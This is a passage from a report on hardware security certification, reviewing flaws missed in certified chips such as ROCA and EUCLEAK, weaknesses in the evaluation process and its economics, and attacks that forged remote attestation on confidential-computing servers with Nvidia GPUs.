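These correlations do not show that evaluation made the flaws less severe, because products at different levels also differ in other ways. A database that runs in thousands of companies attracts more researchers than a specialised encryption device at EAL5, and has more functions that can go wrong. The analysis does not adjust for product type or popularity. One of the strongest correlations is with configuration management, the developer's control over which files go into which build. A company that keeps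 good build records may write better code whether or not a laboratory inspects its products.

Flaw remediation is positively correlated with the number of published flaws, although the researchers tested only for negative correlations. Vendors with a procedure for repairing flaws may publish more of the flaws they have, in which case a higher count could be a good sign.

A better test would compare certified products with similar uncertified ones. The sec-certs database contains only certified products, so it cannot provide that comparison.

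### Flaws that vendors place outside the certificate

When a vendor makes a minor change to a certified product, the authority can extend the certificate through a maintenance update without a full new evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 of these updates for products that had a published flaw. In one, the vendor left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to keep it switched off. Another update came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued. Several vendors argued that a flaw lay outside the target of evaluation, and gave their reasons in an impact analysis that is not public.

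A flaw can leave the buyer exposed even if it does not contradict the product's certificate. A network camera with the Norwegian certificate SERTIT-115 is an extreme example. Its evaluation was based on the assumption that no attacker could connect a malicious device to the local network, so the laboratory probably did not test the camera's network interface. A break-in over that network would therefore not contradict the certificate.

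In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky and colleagues also found that some vendors responded to a flaw by narrowing the certificate's scope instead of fixing the product. This may be reasonable for a component that nobody can update. But a buyer who sees that the product is still certified could easily conclude that the vendor has fixed the flaw. The researchers recommend publishing the impact analyses, which would let outsiders check whether a flaw was really out of scope.

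### The main cases

The individual cases partly make up for the missing smartcard data. All except the PIN-entry devices involve cryptographic code in security chips or cards. Where possible, the table gives one certificate for each case and the time from that certificate to public disclosure of the flaw.

| Case | Product | Certificate | Time undetected | Within the evaluated claims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
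| PIN-entry devices (2008) | Ingenico i3300 and Dione Xtreme payment terminals | Evaluated, but not certified by the national scheme | Unclear | Cannot be settled from public documents |
| ROCA (2017) | Infineon security chips with RSA library 1.02.013 | BSI-DSZ-CC-0758-2012, among others | At least 5 years | Probably |
| TPM-Fail (2019) | ST33TPHF2ESPI security processor | ANSSI-CC-2018/41 | About 1 year | Probably |
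| Minerva (2019) | Athena IDProtect smartcard | ANSSI-CC-2012/23 | About 7 years | Probably for the card, but not for the library it used |
| EUCLEAK (2024) | Infineon security chips with elliptic-curve libraries | About 80 evaluations | 14 years | Yes |

### The PIN-entry devices

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge examined two card payment terminals used in British shops. They found that an attacker with basic technical skills could tap the connection between a customer's card and the terminal and collect card details and PINs. The terminals' tamper protections mostly worked as intended, but the designers had combined them badly and left this connection exposed.

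The payment industry described the terminals as "Common Criteria evaluated", but they had no certificate from the British scheme and the evaluation report was not public. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the laboratory had missed the weakness or the sponsor had excluded it from the evaluation. Either way, checking each protection separately would not have been enough to find it.

### ROCA and the Estonian identity cards

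RSA keys come in pairs, with a public key that anyone may see and a private key that the owner keeps secret. ROCA was a flaw in how an Infineon library generated these pairs. For some keys, an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one without physical access to the chip. *sec-certs*, a presentation by Matyas and Svenda (2026), puts the number of affected devices at more than a billion.

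Products affected by the Infineon RSA key generation flaw included security processors in millions of computers, according to *Infineon RSA Key Generation Issue*, a notice from Yubico, which makes login tokens. Keys that a user had generated elsewhere and then loaded onto a Yubico token were not affected.

Estonia used chips with the flawed library in its national identity cards, which citizens can also use to vote online. The government learned of the flaw only in early September 2017, shortly before municipal elections. An Austrian company had sent an incident notice to EU member states in June, but it named two other card products and the firm that assembled them, not Infineon.

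An analyst could have traced the problem through the public certificates, but not easily. Certificates for layered products refer to the certificates of their components, so an analyst who started from the two cards in the Austrian notice could find their Infineon chip and more than a hundred other certificates that referred to it. The Estonian card's certificate was not among them because the card used a different Infineon chip with the same library. To find it, the analyst would have had to know that the library was the common factor and search for its version number.

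The chips' certificates listed the library, so ROCA was probably a failure within the evaluated claims. The weakness came from the way the library chose its RSA keys, and RSA itself remained sound. The German BSI's policy of not rating the strength of cryptographic algorithms therefore probably does not excuse the failure.

ROCA also shows how far one flaw can spread through certified products. As of November 2023, 77 other certified products depended directly or indirectly on a single Infineon chip with the vulnerable library. Janovsky and colleagues examined 15 groups of linked products and found that, on average, a serious flaw in the most widely used component could reach about 70% of the group. They left out the largest group, with 707 products, because it was too big to check by hand. A product that refers to a flawed component may not use the flawed function.

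Matyas and Svenda have since updated the database to 5,780 certified products and report that the ten most widely used components appear in 16% of active smartcards. They do not update the earlier count of products with known flaws. Widely used components tend to hold higher assurance levels, so the chips whose failure would do the most damage are among the most thoroughly evaluated.

National authorities try to limit this risk by requiring regular reassessment of components. The German and Dutch schemes, for example, require the oldest certificate in a layered product to be re-evaluated every 18 months. Among the smartcard certificates that Janovsky and colleagues examined, 1% in the Dutch scheme relied on an older component certificate, compared with 23% in the German scheme. Unpublished reassessments may explain some of the difference.

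### TPM-Fail and Minerva

Both flaws discovered in 2019 involved ECDSA, a widely used method of making digital signatures. In each case, the time the chip took to sign varied slightly with a secret number used in the calculation, a leak that evaluators call a timing side channel. An attacker who timed enough signatures could work out the private key.

The TPM-Fail timing flaw affected several trusted platform modules, including an STMicroelectronics chip that had both a Common Criteria certificate and a validation under FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. Its discoverers named one affected Common Criteria certificate. Janovsky and colleagues used their database to find six with matching firmware versions. Signing with a protected key is a central purpose of such a chip, so the flaw was probably within the evaluated claims, but a firm answer depends on the claims about timing in the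 security target.

Minerva affected the Athena IDProtect smartcard, which also held both kinds of certificate. Its discoverers traced the problem to a separately certified cryptographic library from Atmel. The library offered "secure" and "fast" sets of elliptic-curve functions. According to its security target, the fast functions had no protection against certain side-channel attacks. The card's developer had probably used them by mistake.

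By that account, the library's certificate was accurate because its security target disclosed the limitation. The failure was in the card, whose developer and evaluators should have checked that it used the library correctly. Composite evaluation relies on the second laboratory to make this check, which seems to have gone wrong here. Another 32 certificates refer to versions of the library that may have the same problem.

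Certification documents helped the Minerva researchers find the cause of the flaw and identify other products at risk, but such documents can also help attackers. In 2021, researchers extracted a signing key from Google's Titan security token by observing the electromagnetic signals from its NXP chip. They had first used public certification reports to find smartcards with similar chips that were easier to study.

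### EUCLEAK and the 80 evaluations

In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab published another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library, which he called EUCLEAK. As in TPM-Fail and Minerva, part of the ECDSA calculation took a variable amount of time. Roche measured the variation from the chip's electromagnetic signals and recovered the private key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a login token made by Yubico. An attacker needs a few minutes with the opened device, then up to a day of calculation.

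NinjaLab reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. In *EUCLEAK*, the slides for a talk, Roche (2025) counted 77 certification reports and 27 maintenance reports for four families of Infineon chips. The 77 certifications were not all independent attempts to find the flaw, because a recertification reuses earlier results and the same laboratory often carries it out. Vendors also pay the laboratories, which may affect how hard the laboratories look.

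Even so, the laboratories had an advantage over Roche, because evaluations at these levels include the product's implementation, while he had to reconstruct it from the outside. He did this by studying an older smartcard from another company, Feitian, that had a similar chip and let him run his own programs. His project timeline begins in 2022 and includes a failed attack before the successful one.

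The flaw fell within the evaluated claims. The security-chip profile covers leakage of secrets through power use or radiation, and most of the certificates included AVA_VAN.5. For one affected chip family, the German BSI's report lists the confidentiality of keys during elliptic-curve calculations as a property the chip must protect.

The flaw affected Infineon's trusted platform modules and all YubiKey 5 tokens with firmware older than version 5.7. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) reported that another company's login token was also affected. NinjaLab listed passports, cryptocurrency wallets and cars as other products that contain Infineon chips, but had not tested the attack on them.

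### How the companies and the German BSI responded

Infineon wrote a patch for its library, but as far as NinjaLab knew when it published the flaw, the patched version had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Roche's slides from March 2025 record no public statement from Infineon.

Yubico had already replaced Infineon's library with its own in firmware 5.7, which it began shipping in May 2024, a month after NinjaLab informed it of the flaw. Owners of older tokens could not install the new firmware because Yubico considers firmware updates a security risk and does not allow them. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rated the flaw as moderate, with a severity score of 4.9 out of 10, and offered no general replacement programme.

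The affected products included the older YubiKeys for customers who need FIPS validation. On the day of the advisory, the corrected FIPS version was still going through validation, so a customer allowed to buy only validated YubiKeys would have had to choose the flawed version.

The German BSI investigated the consequences for identity documents. It told heise online, for the article *Yubikey cloning attack*, that the attack did not work on German identity cards, passports or residence permits. Some of these documents had used Infineon chips, but not with the vulnerable library.

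It also recertified three Infineon trusted platform modules with updated firmware in 2024, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. A spokesperson said the analysis of other products was still under way. She said manufacturers would tell their customers about any updates, and that products without an update might have to be managed as a known risk. An end user several steps down the supply chain would therefore depend on each company to pass the warning on.

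Recertification did not always remove the affected library. Roche's slides show nine new certificates for Infineon chips that still included a library version he considered vulnerable. One of these chip families received another certificate in July 2025, at EAL6 with a procedure for repairing flaws. The German BSI's report (2025) lists four permitted versions of the library for RSA and elliptic-curve functions. According to Roche, only version 3.35.001 fixes the flaw.

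The BSI states that no attack with "high" potential succeeded against this product, "provided that all measures required by the developer are applied". Infineon's new manuals for the three older versions are dated August 2024, after NinjaLab warned Yubico but before the public announcement. The manuals may tell programmers how to avoid the flaw, but Infineon supplies them only to its customers. A company that buys a card with this chip should therefore ask which library version it contains and, if it is an older one, whether the card's software follows the new manual.

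For the oldest family of chips, which accounts for 41 of the 77 certification reports, Roche knew of no corrected library at all.

### Physical access and the cost of an attack

NinjaLab cautions that EUCLEAK requires physical access, expensive equipment, custom software and technical skill, and that people are still safer with an affected token than without one. A thief would have to take the token, open it, measure its signals and use the key before the owner reported the loss. On this view, certification partly succeeded, because after 14 years the published attack still required possession of the device, and most fraudsters have easier ways to break into an account.

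The argument is persuasive about the risk to ordinary users, but it does not excuse the evaluation, because AVA_VAN.5 is supposed to cover attackers with physical access to the chip and specialised equipment. To defend the evaluation formally, someone would have to show that EUCLEAK scores at least 31 points, the AVA_VAN.5 threshold. Neither Infineon nor the German BSI appears to have published such a score.

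The attack also took less effort once Roche had explained the method. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group reproduced it in two weeks with equipment partly made in its own laboratory. The scoring rules allow for this by rating the effort of discovering an attack separately from the effort of using it later.

This defence is weaker for ROCA, because an attacker needed only a public key. The case for partial success is stronger only for flaws such as EUCLEAK, and it assumes that the owner wants to protect the device. A data centre owner who did not could repeat the attack on every accelerator with the same flaw.

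The harm from a flaw also depends on which key it exposes. YubiKeys carry an attestation key, which lets a website check that a token is a genuine Yubico product. Yubico warned that an attacker who recovered this key could create a fake token that passed the check. A similar flaw in an accelerator would expose the identity key that its reports of location and software depend on.

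## What evaluators and economists report about the process

Patel saw evaluations go wrong from inside a laboratory, and his account partly explains how laboratories missed flaws in certified products. Researchers in security economics have looked instead at who chooses and pays the laboratory, and who loses when it does poor work.

### Nine kinds of failure

Patel sorts the recurring problems into nine classes, roughly in the order in which an evaluator meets them.

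| Class | What goes wrong | Main cause, according to Patel |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The boundary is too wide or too narrow, or assumptions remove important functions | Marketing staff or consultants set the scope before anyone checks what evidence exists |
| Profile conformance | The product lacks something the protection profile demands | The vendor chose the profile for market access without comparing it with the product |
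| Requirement coverage | The product behaves differently from its security target | The vendor copied claims from an older version or a specification sheet |
| Evidence | Documents and test records do not support the verdict | Staff treat evidence as a by-product |
| Cryptography | The vendor cannot show where random numbers come from or that old keys are gone | Other companies made the components |
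| Functional testing | Tests reach less of the product than the certificate implies | Early design decisions made some functions hard to test |
| Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for an all-out attack | The search for unknown flaws has no natural end, but an evaluation does |
| Guidance | The manual does not lead to the evaluated configuration | Its writers never tried it on a new device |
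| Drift | The product and its settings change after certification | The certificate describes one version at one time |

He attributes seven of the nine to decisions that a product team controls, often made long before it contacts a laboratory. The other two, vulnerability analysis and drift, come from limits in the evaluation model itself, so a careful vendor can reduce them but cannot prevent them.

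Patel does not say how common any class is, and client confidentiality kept him from describing the evaluations he worked on. He worked at one US laboratory, mostly on cryptographic tests, evidence and manuals. His description of uneven testing draws on that work, but for scope, vulnerability analysis and drift he relies mainly on public documents and other people's research. Laboratories that spend weeks attacking smartcard chips may work quite differently.

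### Functions outside the boundary

A function outside the evaluation boundary can make a certified device insecure. The IBM 4758, an add-on card that stored banks' cryptographic keys, held the highest FIPS 140 rating and had a protective mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) explain how an attacker could use such a function to extract the keys without touching any of these protections.

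The evaluation covered the hardware and core software but left out the banking software that decided what users could do with the keys. That software was supposed to prevent any one person from learning a bank's most sensitive keys. It released a 112-bit key only after encrypting it under another 112-bit key, because an attacker can find a 56-bit key by trying every possibility. But it did not bind the two 56-bit halves of a 112-bit key together. An attacker could have the card generate two 56-bit keys, find both by trial, and join them into a 112-bit key. In 2001, finding both took two days. The card would then release the bank's other keys encrypted under the joined key, which the attacker knew.

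In *Certification and Evaluation*, a 2009 paper from the same Cambridge laboratory, Anderson and Fuloria report that most of IBM's customers had not realised the certificate excluded this software. An accelerator's certificate could mislead in the same way if it covered the chip that holds the identity key but not the firmware that controls what the chip signs.

### Testing where testing is easy

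Many network products can both accept and start encrypted connections. To test how a router accepts connections, the evaluator starts them from a laboratory computer and can vary one setting at a time. Testing the router's outgoing connections depends on whatever controls the vendor built in, and Patel sometimes had to copy test tools onto the device. Evaluators therefore tend to test outgoing connections less thoroughly, but the certificate records the same pass for both.

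Some failures are hard to cause in a test. A vendor may claim that its device shuts down if its source of random numbers degrades, but testers often cannot degrade the source from outside. The vendor then supplies a special build for the test, so the laboratory examines something slightly different from the product on sale. An accelerator that destroys itself when opened would pose a similar problem, because the laboratory would have to use up many chips or accept a test version that reports the alarm without destroying itself.

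Evaluators test requirements one at a time. For example, they may check that a device rejects a revoked digital certificate and that it can resume an interrupted session, but not check whether it resumes a session after the certificate has been revoked.

### A bounded search for weaknesses

In evaluations against NIAP's profiles, vulnerability analysis means searching public sources for known flaws and then testing whether they affect the product. The assumed attacker has only basic attack potential. Patel gives the example of a device that contains an outdated encryption library. An evaluator can look up the library's published flaws in minutes, but only if they know the device contains it.

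Evaluators also work to a deadline. No prescribed step leads them to an unknown flaw, so finding one depends heavily on their skill and the time they have left. Even the far more demanding evaluations of Infineon's chips missed the EUCLEAK flaw.

### Drift and the patch dilemma

After a product is certified, administrators change its settings for good reasons, such as enabling an old encryption method so that an old machine can connect. They may also forget to switch off a troubleshooting option. Either can take the product out of its evaluated configuration without any warning. Some administrators never set up that configuration, because vendors often describe it in a separate supplement that few customers read.

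When a vendor releases a security patch for a certified firewall, operators who install it are no longer running the certified version. Operators who have to stay certified therefore keep running software with a known flaw. Patel observes that fleets of certified products end up divided between patched and certified versions.

Assurance continuity, a set of procedures for carrying a certificate over to a changed product, is meant to shorten this wait. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the rules of the international recognition arrangement, provides for three procedures:

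- **Maintenance** is for minor changes. The vendor analyses the effect of each change, and the authority adds the new version to the existing certificate if it agrees that assurance has not suffered.
- **Re-evaluation** is for major changes. A laboratory examines the new version, reusing earlier results where it can, and the authority issues a new certificate.
- **Re-assessment** is for an unchanged product. A laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis to see whether the product withstands newer attacks.

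Maintenance is the quickest option, but it relies heavily on the vendor, and the rules assume that the authority has "an appropriate level of trust" in the vendor's evidence. Maintenance also gives no assurance against attacks discovered since the original certificate, though a buyer who sees a recent maintenance date could easily assume that it does. According to *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, a 2024 edition has replaced these rules.

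*Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Information Security Corporation CertAgent/Dhuma v8.0* (2024), published by the US validation scheme, CCEVS, describes an update to CertAgent, software for issuing digital certificates. The vendor, Information Security Corporation, wanted to replace a web-server component that had published flaws. The new version's release notes are dated 29 July 2024. The vendor submitted its impact analysis nearly 14 weeks later, on 1 November, and CCEVS issued its report on 2 December, 18 weeks after the release notes.

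The vendor listed more than 30 changes to the component, rated each one minor and ran its own tests. It found three published flaws in the old component, but none affected CertAgent because it did not use the vulnerable functions. Waiting was therefore probably harmless, but if one of the flaws had been exploitable, customers bound to the certified version would have been exposed for months.

The authority caused only part of the delay. The final security target for the older version is dated 23 August, so the vendor had probably finished the new version before the old one was certified. For the next patch, CCEVS issued its report on 10 March 2025, three days after the date of the vendor's impact analysis. In this case the vendor's preparation took longer than the official review, although Patel blames the gap on schemes that move more slowly than attackers.

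In the EU, an urgent patch may take the slowest route, because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) gives fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, which requires re-evaluation. A vendor can prepare for this by having its patch management process assessed as part of the original certification, which is an option under EUCC. Customers then depend on the vendor to follow that process for each patch.

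### Who pays and who bears the loss

Anderson and Fuloria start from a well-known economic model of the used-car market, in which half the cars in a town are good and worth $2,000, and half are bad and worth $1,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will offer about $1,500. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so mostly bad cars remain for sale and the price falls towards $1,000. Security products have the same problem because vendors know more about their quality than buyers do.

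A certificate can help customers tell good vendors from bad ones if it costs good vendors less to earn. In a hypothetical example, certification adds €2 million to a vendor's profit, before the cost of getting certified. A careful vendor can earn the certificate for €500,000, while a careless one would first need €3 million of repairs, so it doesn't apply. But if a lenient laboratory will pass the careless vendor's product unrepaired for €600,000, both vendors get certified and customers can't use the certificate to tell them apart.

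Moore reports in *Economics*, a set of lecture slides, that 5.4% of websites with the TRUSTe privacy seal distributed spam or malware, compared with 2.5% of all sites. The seal involved far less scrutiny than a Common Criteria evaluation, so the figures show only that a weak certificate can attract untrustworthy sellers.

Murdoch and colleagues argue that vendors, who choose and pay the laboratory, will prefer one that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Someone else often bears the loss from a missed flaw. In card payments, banks cited the security of certified systems when they refused to refund customers for disputed transactions. Anderson and Fuloria think this gave banks less reason to prevent fraud, and note that UK card fraud rose by half in the three years after chip-and-PIN cards arrived. They do not separate this effect from other possible causes of the rise.

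The conflict would be worse for an accelerator used to monitor its owner. A firewall buyer wants the firewall to work, but an AI company that has to prove to a regulator how much computation it used might prefer a chip whose counter it can alter. The chipmaker and its customer could then both benefit from a lenient laboratory, and the regulator would bear the loss.

### The safeguards and the evidence for them

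The designers of the Common Criteria foresaw a race to the bottom, so they required laboratories to hold a licence that the authority can withdraw. Anderson and Fuloria in 2009, and Murdoch and colleagues in 2012, knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence. Some may have lost theirs since, and the lack of known withdrawals could also mean that most laboratories did good work. But the threat of losing a licence cannot discipline a laboratory whose name is kept secret, as happened with the PIN-entry device.

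Authorities also review the laboratory's work, and there is some evidence that this helps. Patel cites a 2015 security target from the Canadian scheme. According to the document's revision history, the vendor widened the boundary in response to the certifier's comments. Reviewers can notice a missing function or an unsupported verdict, but they are less likely to find a flaw the laboratory did not test for.

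They may also have political reasons to stay quiet. In the late 1990s, the British and German governments thought French proposals for digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, were insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and had a British laboratory evaluate it. The British government could not challenge the result without casting doubt on its own licensing system, and it let the French proposal through.

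A reputation for strictness may not bring a laboratory more business. Murdoch and colleagues report that strict laboratories complained of losing business, but the complaints come from interested parties and include no figures. Vendors may also lose little when researchers find flaws in certified products. Oracle advertised its certified products as "unbreakable" and researchers soon found flaws in them, but senior Oracle staff still considered the campaign a great success in sales.

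Anderson and Fuloria trust liability more than any other safeguard. Insurers helped create certification for steam boilers in the nineteenth century because they paid for the explosions. Similarly, owners of power stations and factories suffer the loss when someone sabotages their control systems, and they have the expertise to question vendors. The oil company Shell had agreed to push its suppliers towards one private certification scheme. Anderson and Fuloria thought it was too early to judge such schemes. ABB, which sells control systems, funded Fuloria's research.

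Assigning liability to the wrong party can also destroy a market. European law presumed that signatures from certified electronic-signature devices were valid, which could make owners liable for signatures they had never made, and few people bought the devices.

These arguments rest on individual cases, and neither Cambridge paper compares vendor-paid evaluations with similar ones that a buyer or government paid for. The government did the evaluations under the older US system, but they often took two or three years, and certified products lagged well behind the market. Murdoch and colleagues accept that there were good economic reasons to use commercial laboratories. They suggest that manufacturers should perhaps not be free to choose the laboratory, or the type and level of certification, when other people have to rely on the result.

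### Proposed changes

Patel's main proposal is a command that lets an administrator check whether a product is in its evaluated configuration. Cryptographic modules have had a similar indicator for years, and some vendors already supply tools for this check. The command would detect a changed setting or an unapproved version, but not whether the certified version had since become vulnerable. Someone who distrusts the operator would also need proof that the output was unaltered and came from the real device.

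He also wants vendors to disclose the software libraries in their products, with version numbers, so that evaluators know which flaws to search for. Customers could check the same list when someone publishes a new flaw. Since December 2025, EU rules have required certification reports to list every evaluated component and its version, but these lists can still omit components outside the target of evaluation.

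Murdoch and colleagues want certification reports to be public wherever outsiders have to rely on them. Banks had asked courts to accept certification as evidence while withholding the reports, so customers' experts could not check them for exclusions. The European Commission's 2025 amendment partly addresses this. It requires ENISA to publish each product's security target, edited where necessary, and the certification report must name the laboratory and describe the settings it tested. The laboratory's full technical report remains confidential.

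Murdoch and colleagues also propose checking products where customers install them and recertifying them when criminals develop better methods. The 1970 Ware Report, a US study of computer security that influenced the Orange Book, had already recommended installation checks and periodic recertification.

More published information helps only if buyers use it. In her interview with Zorz, Bakhtina said that the main certification document is usually up to 100 pages long, and that a procurement manager new to the scheme could need more than an hour to find the version, configuration and exclusions. Patel suggests publishing the evaluated configuration in a form that software can check. He thinks the format is the easier part and doubts that procurement departments would act on the extra detail.

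## Remote attestation and the attacks that defeated it

A certificate covers a type of device and one version of its software. A customer cannot use it to determine whether a remote machine is such a device or what software it is running. Customers who do not trust the machine's operator usually check both through remote attestation. In 2025, researchers forged attestations on current servers with equipment costing less than $1,000.

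### From the factory key to the accepted report

Suppose a hospital rents a server with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU to run a language model on patients' notes. The cloud company controls the building and the hypervisor, the program that divides a server among its customers. The hospital's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a trusted execution environment (TEE) large enough to hold a complete operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor cannot read it.

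Intel's system for such machines is called TDX. For the GPU's part of the procedure, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the steps from Nvidia's drivers, patents and intercepted messages, because Nvidia's public overviews leave many details undefined. Attestation of the whole server works roughly as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into fuses in the GPU and certifies it. Intel's processors have a counterpart, the Provisioning Certification Key.
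2. At start-up, the GPU checks the signature on each piece of firmware before running it. It then combines a fused secret with hashes of the firmware to derive an attestation key, which it certifies with its identity key. The processor hashes the image of the hospital's virtual machine when the hypervisor creates it.
3. A verifier, the program that checks the evidence, asks for a report and sends a random number so that nobody can answer with an old one. The GPU returns 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a setting, and signs them with its attestation key. The processor produces its own report, which a protected Intel program called the quoting enclave checks and signs.
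4. The verifier follows the signatures back to the manufacturers. The GPU's chain has five certificates. The verifier supplies its own copy of the last one, Nvidia's root certificate, in case an attacker has tampered with the driver's copy. It also asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.
5. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed lists of expected hashes for that driver and firmware, and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

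If everything matches, the hospital can let the GPU start work. During start-up, the virtual machine and the GPU agree on secret keys for the data they exchange. These keys tie the later traffic to the GPU that the verifier checked.

### What an accepted report establishes

As long as the signing keys remain secret, an accepted report identifies a genuine processor and GPU and shows what software they started with. The hospital still has to decide whether to trust that software. Nvidia's lists contain hashes of firmware it has released, but that firmware may have undiscovered flaws, and no independent laboratory has to examine it. A certification authority could help by publishing the hashes of each evaluated configuration, so that the verifier could reject firmware that no laboratory had evaluated.

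The hashes also date from start-up. If an intruder exploits a flaw in the hospital's software an hour later, the software's hash stays the same, and a new report may look as valid as the first.

The records also do not cover the machine's physical state. They contain hashes of firmware and settings, and attaching a device to the memory does not change either one.

### Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations

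Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and extended it in Blackwell (which includes the B200). In both, the GPU works with a confidential virtual machine on the server's main processor. That virtual machine configures the GPU and holds the sensitive data before sending it to the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

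| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Processor to GPU | Encrypted, through a shared buffer outside the protected memory | The same, as of early 2026 |
| GPU to GPU | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| Data in GPU memory | Unencrypted, behind access controls | Accounts conflict; probably unencrypted |

The clearest improvement is in NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Hopper leaves this traffic unencrypted for speed, so someone who taps the links or switches could read or alter it. Gu and colleagues expected Blackwell to encrypt it. Asad and Grunseid (2026) confirmed this in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* and measured the effect on performance on a server with eight B200s.

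Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, found that with well-configured software, confidential computing reduced the speed of serving a large language model by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Poor configurations reduced it by 30% to 40%. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10% to 13%, entirely because of encrypted traffic between GPUs. Confidential computing would therefore slow a developer most during training, which is the activity that compute-reporting rules concern. The study measured only performance, not whether the protection works.

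The conflict in the last row of the table is about whether data in GPU memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that Blackwell keeps it encrypted, but their list of encrypted channels does not include memory. Gu and colleagues explain that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while it works on them, and that Hopper protects them by blocking access from the host. Their account is more specific, and it agrees with the SL5 draft, which also treats weights in accelerator memory as unencrypted. Until Nvidia specifies otherwise, a buyer should assume that Blackwell's memory is unencrypted too.

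Gu and colleagues also tested how well Hopper protects data on its way between the processor and the GPU. They used one H100 in a server with AMD processors, and traced six kinds of transfer. The GPU and the virtual machine encrypt most bulk data and commands, but leave some of the surrounding information exposed in shared memory:

- On the main command channel, the contents of commands are encrypted but the queue's headers are not. Someone who controls the host can follow the activity and might reorder, repeat or drop commands.
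- For large transfers on one path, the time taken reveals the approximate size.
- When the GPU erases old data, the signal that it has finished is unprotected, so an attacker could tamper with it.

The researchers did not extract any weights or customer data this way. But most weights and datasets travel through CUDA, Nvidia's software for GPU computing. Because the relevant parts of CUDA are closed-source, the researchers could only infer how that path should work and could not check it.

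The researchers also scanned about 4.2 million addresses for the GPU's control registers in confidential mode and found 1,042 that still returned values to the host. They could not tell whether any of these registers posed a risk, because Nvidia has not published what most of them do. They reported all their findings to Nvidia. A laboratory evaluating the GPU at EAL4 would have access to the implementation and could answer these questions, which is a practical argument for certification.

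### Three attacks through the memory

The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before storing it in memory chips on the motherboard. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeated this protection with an interposer, a small device between the memory and the rest of the server. The attacks affect Intel's TDX and AMD's equivalent (SEV-SNP), as well as Intel's older SGX, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

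| Attack | Universities | Memory type | Systems defeated | What the interposer does | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Redirects access to memory | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | DDR4 | SGX | Observes memory traffic | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech and Purdue | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Observes memory traffic | Under $1,000 |

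Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the Battering RAM and WireTap attacks at $50 to $1,000. The individual cost for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, and the one for WireTap comes from Cyber Security News' *New WireTap Attack Break Server SGX To Exfiltrate Sensitive Data*.

Battering RAM shows why a check at start-up is not enough. The researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), say that the interposer starts redirecting protected addresses to locations the attacker controls only later, when a switch is flipped. The attacker can then corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents. Intel and AMD had fixed BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team, in software, but SecurityWeek reported that the researchers confirmed no software or firmware update could repair the flaw behind Battering RAM.

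WireTap only observes the traffic. According to Intel, the researchers matched encrypted values to the data behind them to build a kind of dictionary. Intel acknowledges that an attacker could use either method to obtain SGX attestation keys, which can be used to forge reports.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended this approach to newer servers in *TEE.fail*. They note that earlier work had put the cost of observing memory traffic at around $170,000, and they did it for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment. On an Intel server, they extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, the factory-certified key that starts the processor's chain of signatures. Intel's status for the machine was "UpToDate", so the attack did not depend on missing updates. With this key, they could sign a report for any software on any processor, and a verifier would accept it.

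The researchers then used the forged reports against Nvidia's system. They did not need to extract a key from the GPU, because they could present a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection. A verifier can rely on a GPU's report only if it can also trust the virtual machine connected to that GPU, and the forged processor report meant it no longer could. In the hospital's case, the cloud company could read the patients' notes while the hospital's checks continued to pass.

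Protecting the attestation keys alone would not have been enough. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose members use SGX to keep transactions private. They extracted a key directly from one member's protected program and obtained the master key for the whole network without forging a report.

On AMD's latest processors, researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a standard cryptographic library, running inside a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's signing code was designed to take the same time whatever the key, which is the usual defence against timing flaws such as TPM-Fail and Minerva, but the information leaked through the encrypted memory traffic instead. AMD had also added a feature that hides encrypted memory from a malicious hypervisor, but it does not stop someone who physically taps the memory.

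The underlying weakness comes from Intel's decision to support more encrypted memory. The older version of SGX for personal computers could detect altered memory and the replay of old contents, but it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. To support up to 1 TB on servers, Intel dropped those protections and adopted deterministic encryption, which always gives the same result for the same data in the same place. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

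### The vendors' reply

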